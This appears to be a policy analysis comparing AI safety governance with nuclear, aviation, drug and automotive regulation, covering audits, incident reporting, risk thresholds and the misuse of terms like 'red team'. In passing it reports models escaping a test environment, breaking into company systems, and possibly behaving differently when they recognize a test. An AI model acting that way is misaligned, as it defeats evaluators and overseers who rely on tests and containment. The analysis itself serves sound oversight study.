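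Mature safety-critical industries use both thresholds agreed in advance and repeated checks. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies must then show that their products are safe enough, and government or independent inspectors check repeatedly. AI companies, by contrast, mainly governed themselves, although laws have since begun to change this.

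An outside authority can also fail. The NRC and the FAA had the legal power to stop Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX, but relied heavily on the companies' information and assumptions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which found that officials and companies followed formal procedures while strategically overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". A second body with no approval of its own to defend helped in several of the five cases. For example, the NTSB investigates aviation accidents but does not certify aircraft, so it can criticize the FAA's decisions without criticizing its own.

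Several proposals would bring parts of this system to AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information examine whole companies. The auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management periodically, with extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and would monitor fast-changing systems automatically. A finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed. The paper warns that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an official body to supervise the auditors.

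*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) focuses on warnings after release. A company would first write a structured argument that its model doesn't threaten national security. It would then have to tell the government within 24 hours about any event that weakened a claim in the argument, even if the event did no harm. Under a rule like this, the Lion Air flight that landed safely would have counted as an incident, because its crew did not react as Boeing's analysis assumed. The proposal depends on the claims being specific, since hardly any event can contradict a vague one. It also covers only public models, so it would have missed the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026.

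### Borrowed words

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of using safety engineering terms in ways that strip them of their meaning. Their main subject is military AI, but much of the criticism applies more widely. Engineers use a safety case to argue that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use, judged against an existing limit. In its framework, Google DeepMind instead proposed using a safety case to help set a target for its safeguards, which blurs the difference between choosing a standard and showing that a product meets it. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization can detect and respond to it, but AI companies use the term for almost any attempt to get harmful answers out of a model.

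There is also the question of who has the right to choose the limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which are acceptable. Starr did propose an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people exposed, based on the risks that people accept in daily life. But he was making a proposal to the public, which is different from a company privately deciding the limit for a product it sells.

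This is the strongest part of Khlaaf and West's argument, and the five cases support it. NASA's managers, Boeing and Davis-Besse's owner all had schedules or costs to consider when they judged how much risk was acceptable. Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they dismiss dangerous capabilities as speculative, because models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. They also insist on judging safety in one defined setting. That works better for a system that helps aim weapons than for model weights, which a thief could use for anything.

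A standard scale in their paper shows how far AI safeguards are from engineering practice. Equipment at the lowest of the scale's four safety levels may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, at the second level 0.1 to 1 percent, and at the highest 0.001 to 0.01 percent. Attackers' success rates in Gray Swan's November contest ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 percent, so the best safeguards would reach only the second level and the worst wouldn't reach the first. The comparison is rough because the contestants were trying to cause failures, though anyone planning a serious attack would do the same.

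Kierans and colleagues describe three views of how closely AI should follow other industries. The first is that existing controls need only minor changes. The second is to keep the engineering methods but add continuous monitoring after release. The third, which they prefer, is to choose a different tool for each kind of harm. That seems the most sensible approach, because a model that gives bad medical advice is much more like a faulty product than a model that helps someone make a weapon is.

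### Where the comparison weakens

AI has no equivalent of the failure rates that engineers use for sensors and valves. *Affirmative safety* proposes that regulators set limits on risk, and gives an illustrative figure of 1 in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. If this meant the risk per year, the 3/n rule implies that confirming it would take about 300,000 years without such an event. Aviation avoids this problem by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts, but two AI filters built on similar models may fail for the same reason. Aviation's method also deals with accidents, and the FAA's guidance explicitly excludes sabotage from the external events it considers. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, and attackers look for the weakest safeguard.

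Testers can start from a medicine's approved uses, or from an aircraft's certified design and its pilots' training. These don't cover everything that happens, since doctors may prescribe a drug for other purposes, but a general-purpose model has no comparable starting point. Testers can check whether it helps a novice make a known weapon, but passing that test is no evidence about fraud, hacking or a use that nobody has thought of. This favors setting thresholds for a few very severe harms and using open-ended testing for the rest, rather than issuing a single certificate of safety.

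AI also changes much faster. Boeing applied to certify the first 737 MAX in June 2012 and received approval in March 2017. At the speed METR measured in November 2026, time horizons would double more than 15 times in that time. AI developers therefore can't copy the pace of aviation certification without effectively halting development, and a faster process will have to accept less evidence. But the MAX shows the danger of assessing a product only once, because a change that seemed limited to one piece of software made the old safety rating wrong.

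Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognized the test, so investigators could eventually find it and ask who had approved it. An AI model may learn to behave differently when it recognizes a test, even if nobody intended it to, and nobody can yet read a model's weights the way one might read a car's code. Independent measurements in ordinary use would help with AI too, but they would be less conclusive because the cars polluted on nearly every journey, while a dangerous model might behave well for months.

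In most of the five cases, people could stop using the product once they knew about the danger. Merck withdrew Vioxx, regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and Volkswagen bought back or repaired its cars. This didn't undo the harm, but it limited further harm, which is why monitoring after approval is worthwhile. An AI company can likewise withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. If it has published the weights, it can warn people and help them defend themselves, but it can't take back the copies.
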